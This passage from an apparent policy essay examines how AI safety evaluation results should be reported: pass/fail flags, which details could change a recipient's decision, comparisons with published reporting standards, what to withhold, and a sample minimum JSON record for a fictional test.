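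A lightweight screen can help decide which models to retest in full. Kadadekar built one from changes in how a model words its refusals, such as whether it still opens them the same way. The screen flagged all ten of the most worrying copies (the nine in the table and one borderline case) for direct safety testing and classed 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. Kadadekar developed the screen on those same copies, so it would need recalibrating for other models.

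Some checks can be repeated often. AIBoMGen periodically scans its software for newly discovered flaws, much as a company can search its SBOMs again, and an evaluator could rerun 500 automated requests every night. Anthropic's biology exercise, in which specialists worked for 16 hours, is much harder to repeat. A single expiry date would be too late for the automated test or too early for the exercise, so it would be better to give each result its own.

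## Which information must survive

An evaluator could attach other details to a result besides an expiry date. Attaching all of them would recreate the full report, which most recipients don't have time to read, so the evaluator needs a way to decide which details to attach and which to leave in the report.

### The decision-reversal test

One way to decide which details to keep is to change each one to another plausible value, holding the others fixed, and ask whether any likely recipient would then decide differently. If so, the detail should be reported with the result. The decision could be whether to buy the model, add a filter or ask for more evidence.

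As in the earlier value calculation, a detail is worth nothing to a recipient whose best action is the same whatever the detail turns out to be.

Whether a detail must be kept depends on what else is in the record. If 10 of 500 answers were unsafe, the record should include those counts but can omit the percentage. Readers can calculate the 2% from the counts, but they couldn't work out the 500 from the 2%.

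When deciding which details to keep, it seems sensible to consider only the kinds of recipient who actually use these results, because for any detail, an evaluator could imagine someone who needs it. A researcher repeating the test would need the temperature setting, for example, but few buyers would change their minds because of it. The settings needed for a rerun can stay in the full report.

### Which details pass the test

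The next table applies the test to the fictional result. The model still passes after every change, so a recipient who saw only the flag would not notice any of them.

| Detail | A plausible change | Who might decide differently |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 20 in 500 instead of 10 | A buyer whose break-even rate is 3% |
| Number of requests | 1 unsafe answer in 50 instead of 10 in 500 | A buyer who wants the whole interval below 5% |
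| Worst category | 2% in every category instead of 8% in one | The company building a public service in that category |
| Severity | One answer could have killed somebody, instead of none | The same company, or an insurer |
| Meaning of "unsafe" | Only specific harmful details count, instead of almost any answer | A buyer comparing two models |
| Threshold and its reason | The evaluator set it after the test instead of before | A regulator |
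| Model version | The evaluator tested the original, not the 4-bit copy on sale | A company that runs the copy on its own computers |
| Safeguards | Off during the test instead of on | The company that plans to remove them |
| Elicitation | The requests included jailbreaks instead of only plain wording | A regulator deciding whether to ask for another test |
| Evaluator and access | The developer instead of an independent laboratory | An insurer |
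| Known limits | English only instead of English and French | A company with French-speaking customers |
| Date | Two years ago instead of last week | Anyone worried about newer attacks |
| Link to the evidence | Missing instead of present | A buyer close to its break-even rate |

The number of requests matters because 1 unsafe answer in 50 and 10 in 500 are both 2%, but the 95% interval is 0.4% to 10.5% for the first and 1.1% to 3.6% for the second. A recipient can calculate the interval from the numbers of unsafe answers and requests, so the record doesn't have to include it. An evaluator who wrote several variants of each request should mention that, since it widens the interval.

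The threshold matters less if the report includes the counts, because a buyer can then apply its own limit instead of the evaluator's 5%. A buyer with no limit of its own can use the reason for the 5% to judge whether the evaluator had similar uses in mind. A regulator also needs to know when the evaluator set the threshold, because an evaluator who sets it after the test can choose one that the model meets.

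Elicitation includes how many times the evaluator tried each request. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 frontier models in which researchers ran each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. The researchers distinguish agents that always fail the same tasks from those that fail unpredictably, because a developer can fix a known set of failures much more easily than unpredictable ones.

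That distinction could reverse a decision about the fictional model. If the same ten of the 500 requests always produce unsafe answers, repeating a request ten times is no more likely to produce one than asking once. But if every request has an independent 2% chance of an unsafe answer, ten attempts will produce at least one 18% of the time. A single run of the 500 requests can't distinguish these cases.

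The recipients need different parts of the list. The invoice company can probably decide from the threshold, the model version, the state of the safeguards and the date. The public service also needs the worst category, the severity, the languages and the number of attempts. The company that plans to remove the safeguards needs a result from testing the model without them, which only an evaluator with that access could supply. An insurer would care most about the counts, the severity and who ran the test, since these affect the price. A regulator needs nearly everything. A deployment check needs the same information as its owner, in fields with fixed names.

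### How published proposals compare

Several groups have published lists of what evaluators should report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets out five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to; the method; the model and its settings; the limitations and uncertainty; and any conflicts of interest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, refined with advice from 23 experts. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides a questionnaire with 27 questions about the test itself.

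| Detail | ISED | STREAM | Eval Factsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result and uncertainty | Listed | Listed | Only how the test deals with uncertainty |
| Result for the worst category | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Scoring rule | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Threshold and its reason | Not listed | Listed, with whether it was set in advance | Not listed |
| Model version | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
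| Safeguards | Only implied by "settings" | Listed | Not listed |
| Elicitation | Listed | Listed | Only the test's standard procedure |
| Evaluator | Conflicts of interest | Not listed | The test's creators |
| Known limits | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Date of the result | Not listed | Not listed | Only the test's release date |

STREAM matches the list above most closely, and it handles thresholds especially well. In one of its examples, an evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill. Reporting only whether the model scored above or below 60% would give both results equal weight.

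McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to explain what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, which Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's biology verdict. Other criteria cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to three reports on frontier models, showing that outsiders can use the criteria as a checklist.

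A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The points measure only reporting, as do the completeness scores in Evaluation Cards, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

A factsheet can save work because its author fills it in once and later results can link to it. The entries on limitations are probably the most useful to recipients. In the examples from Bordes and colleagues, the factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, states that the benchmark is unsuitable for assessing safety because it doesn't test for harmful outputs. The factsheet for ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, includes an estimate that 5% of the labels are wrong. If the grader in the fictional test wrongly marked 5% of safe answers as unsafe, a perfectly safe model would have about 25 of its 500 answers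 marked unsafe, one too many to pass.

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. Its reporting practices, as Princeton University describes them, include analysing uncertainty, qualifying claims, and considering whether to publish the result for each test item as well as the total. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With labelled results for each item, a recipient could work out which category had the worst results, which none of the three lists in the table would guarantee.

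The Princeton researchers want NIST to add the severity of failures and the variation between runs. The Box Commons points out that the draft has no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation, or on results used by non-technical readers such as insurers. It also argues that a result used for certification requires a defined pass mark and a documented chain of custody, which an internal test doesn't need.

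ISED refers evaluators to a report template from CAISI, the NIST centre behind the draft, but cautions that templates must stay flexible. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, is an example of a full report. In it, CAISI assesses the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and lists its own tests and the developer's reported results as separate sources. A regulator could use all of this, but few buyers would read 21 pages for every model they considered.

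Guidance on other kinds of test is still developing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record each change they make to their prompts, why they made it and how it affected the result. However, its guide excludes tests of safeguards and doesn't cover how to interpret results. In November 2026, NIST opened comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI improves people's abilities.

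The lists in the table omit the worst category and the date of the result, perhaps because they were meant for reports read soon after publication. But a pass-or-fail flag can stay in a database for years and reach companies with quite different uses for the model.

### The case for a bare flag

Many recipients are right not to take the time to read a record. Suppose reading a short one costs a company $10 in staff time, and each request the model answers brings in one cent. In the earlier deployer example, a company whose unsafe answers cost 45 times the benefit of a request lost 0.34 of that benefit, or 0.34 cents, per request by seeing only the flag. Reading the record would pay for itself after about 2,900 requests. A company whose unsafe answers cost only ten times the benefit lost nothing by seeing only the flag, so reading could pay for itself only if the company was choosing between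 several models.

The second company can work this out without the record, provided the flag includes the 5% threshold. Its break-even rate is 10%, so any model below 5% is good enough. The company couldn't conclude this from a plain "passed", which is a reason to keep the threshold next to the flag, even though a buyer with the full counts hardly needs it.

Pass/fail flags also suit automation, because a company that updates hundreds of models can't ask a person to weigh the evidence each time. Two people might reach different decisions from the same evidence, and a fixed rule avoids that. It also protects against pressure. A manager with a deadline may find reasons to accept a rate of 6%, but has to override a failed check openly.

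Another argument for a pass-or-fail flag is legal certainty. If the law lets hospitals use certified models, a developer knows in advance what it has to achieve. If hospitals had to weigh a dozen details, nobody could be sure of the answer until a court had ruled. A hospital might even prefer not to receive the details, because it could be blamed for ignoring them. Legal certainty is a good reason to keep the flag, but it doesn't justify discarding the record, because the law can still depend on the flag when the record is kept. The hospital's preference doesn't justify it either, since patients don't benefit from the hospital not knowing the details.

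Small firms worry about the cost of documentation. In its draft templates for AI documentation, NIST reports strong indications from many stakeholders, especially in industry, that standardised documentation would take less time, effort and expertise to write and read. Much of the burden may therefore come from customers asking for the same facts in different forms. Most of the details in the list also take almost no effort to record, because the evaluator already has them when the test ends.

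Some fields do require more work. Repeating the 500 requests with safeguards off doubles the size of the test, and grading severity takes time. A small developer without the resources for this could write "not tested", which takes almost no effort and is much more useful than a missing field to the company that plans to remove the safeguards.

### A flag with a record behind it

These arguments favour a layered result. A recipient first sees the flag, with its threshold and main condition. A short record then gives the details that could reverse a decision and links to the full report, so readers can stop as soon as they know enough.

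No published experiment seems to have measured how many buyers would read the details behind an AI safety flag, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In interviews by Reuel and colleagues, participants regarded some details as essential to their work and others as helpful. This suggests that people will look for what their job requires, but the participants already worked with evaluations or AI policy. The hygiene alerts in San Francisco affected diners even though they added no information, which suggests that many buyers could miss a warning that is one click away.

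Suppose 100 companies receive a pass-or-fail result, and reading the full record would change ten of their decisions. If a fifth of companies open the record, regardless of whether they need it, eight of those ten will still make the wrong choice. The first line should therefore include the conditions most likely to matter, such as "Passed with safeguards on; health advice is above the limit". A company building a health service would then have a clear reason to keep reading.

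Some recipients are more likely to read the record than others. An insurer that misses a weak category may have to pay for the resulting losses, and the Box Commons reports that two insurers, Armilla AI and Relm Insurance, already use evaluation data to set prices. A deployment check will use every field its owner's rule requires, however long the record is.

Federal purchasing would be a good place to test whether people read the record behind a pass/fail flag. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to support AI evaluation in US government procurement. Researchers could give some purchasing officers a flag with a link to the record and others the same flag with the record printed below it, then ask both groups whether the pass still applies with the safeguards removed. If most of the officers given the link got this wrong, the record should always appear with the flag.

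### What evaluators should withhold

Some evidence is too dangerous or too useful to publish in full. ISED identifies three kinds: datasets with hazardous content, such as instructions for making weapons; insights from attacks on a model; and test items that could end up in a later model's training data. It also distinguishes three audiences. This is how its advice could apply to the fictional test:

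| Audience | What it could receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The short record, a description of how the evaluator wrote the requests, and some invented examples |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers | The 500 requests and answers, under controls on who may see them |
| The developer or system owner | The unsafe answers and the requests that caused them, so that it can fix the problems |

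A company that only buys the model doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, although one that builds a product on it might count as a system owner. A buyer may need more information than the public does, and could receive it under a confidentiality agreement.

Giving the developer the failed requests also lets it train on them, so the evaluator should replace them before the next test. ISED warns that releasing even part of a test set is risky because developers can generate similar examples and train on those. It therefore expects evaluators to hold back a large share. For example, in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, volunteers submit models for testing on data they can't see, although its first tasks involve analysing images rather than safety.

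Secrecy can also hide a weak test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing at least one example with the dangerous parts removed and saying how typical it is. In their sample question about modifying a pathogen, they withhold the pathogen and the procedure but report that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. If even that would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it received them.

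Very little of the short record is hazardous. The main worry is the name of the worst category, which tells attackers where to start. Hiding it would achieve little for a public model, because attackers can quickly find the weakness themselves. An attacker who sent 50 requests in the weak category would have a 98% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, compared with 22% in a category with an unsafe-answer rate of 0.5%. An honest buyer might not think to look for the weakness. The wording of a successful jailbreak is more hazardous than the category name because it saves an attacker work.

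### A minimum record for the fictional test

The following record is an original example based on the decision-reversal test and isn't part of any published standard. Health advice as the weak category is an assumption, and some details, such as severity, are invented.

```json
{
  "result": "PASSED",
  "condition": "Safeguards on. Health advice is above the limit.",
  "limit": {
    "unsafeRateBelow": 0.05,
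    "reason": "An unsafe answer costs 20 times the benefit of a request",
    "setBeforeTest": true
  },
  "model": { "name": "example-model-1.0", "digest": "sha256:4b1f..." },
  "counts": [
    { "scope": "All", "safeguards": "on",
      "requests": 500, "unsafe": 10, "severe": 1 },
    { "scope": "Health advice", "safeguards": "on",
      "requests": 100, "unsafe": 8, "severe": 1 },
    { "scope": "All", "safeguards": "off",
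      "requests": 500, "unsafe": 150, "severe": 40 }
  ],
  "unsafeMeans": "Gives specific help with the harm",
  "severeMeans": "Could lead directly to serious injury",
  "method": "One attempt per request, no jailbreaks, no tools",
  "notTested": "Long conversations, languages other than English",
  "evaluator": "Example Laboratory, paid by the developer",
  "access": "Public interface, and the model without safeguards",
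  "tested": "2026-12-01",
  "retestBy": "2027-03-01",
  "withheld": "Requests and answers. A government institute has a copy.",
  "evidence": { "report": "urn:example:report-1", "digest": "sha256:9e07..." }
}
```

The record should have its own type in formats such as in-toto's, so that an older deployment check doesn't act on the first field alone.

The invoice company could stop reading after the first few lines. It will keep the safeguards on and doesn't give health advice. Each unsafe answer loses it ten times the benefit of a request, so it can accept any unsafe-answer rate below 10%. The counts further down support its decision. At a rate of 2%, it expects each request to yield 0.8 of the full benefit, and 0.64 even at 3.6%, the top of the interval. It deploys the model and sets a reminder for the March retest.

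The other company is building a public health service, and an unsafe answer would cost it 30 times the benefit of a request, so it breaks even at an unsafe-answer rate of 3.3%. From the overall rate of 2%, it would have expected to gain 0.4 times that benefit per request. At the 8% rate for health advice, it would lose 1.4 times the benefit. The interval for health advice is 4.1% to 15.0%, so the company would lose money even at the lowest rate in that range. Its users may also try jailbreaks or hold long conversations, which the evaluator didn't test.

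The company therefore doesn't deploy the model as it is. From the record, it can work out that a filter would have to stop about 58% of the unsafe answers to bring the rate down to the company's break-even point. It could ask the developer for the unsafe answers to health questions, build a filter, and have the laboratory test the model and filter together on new requests.
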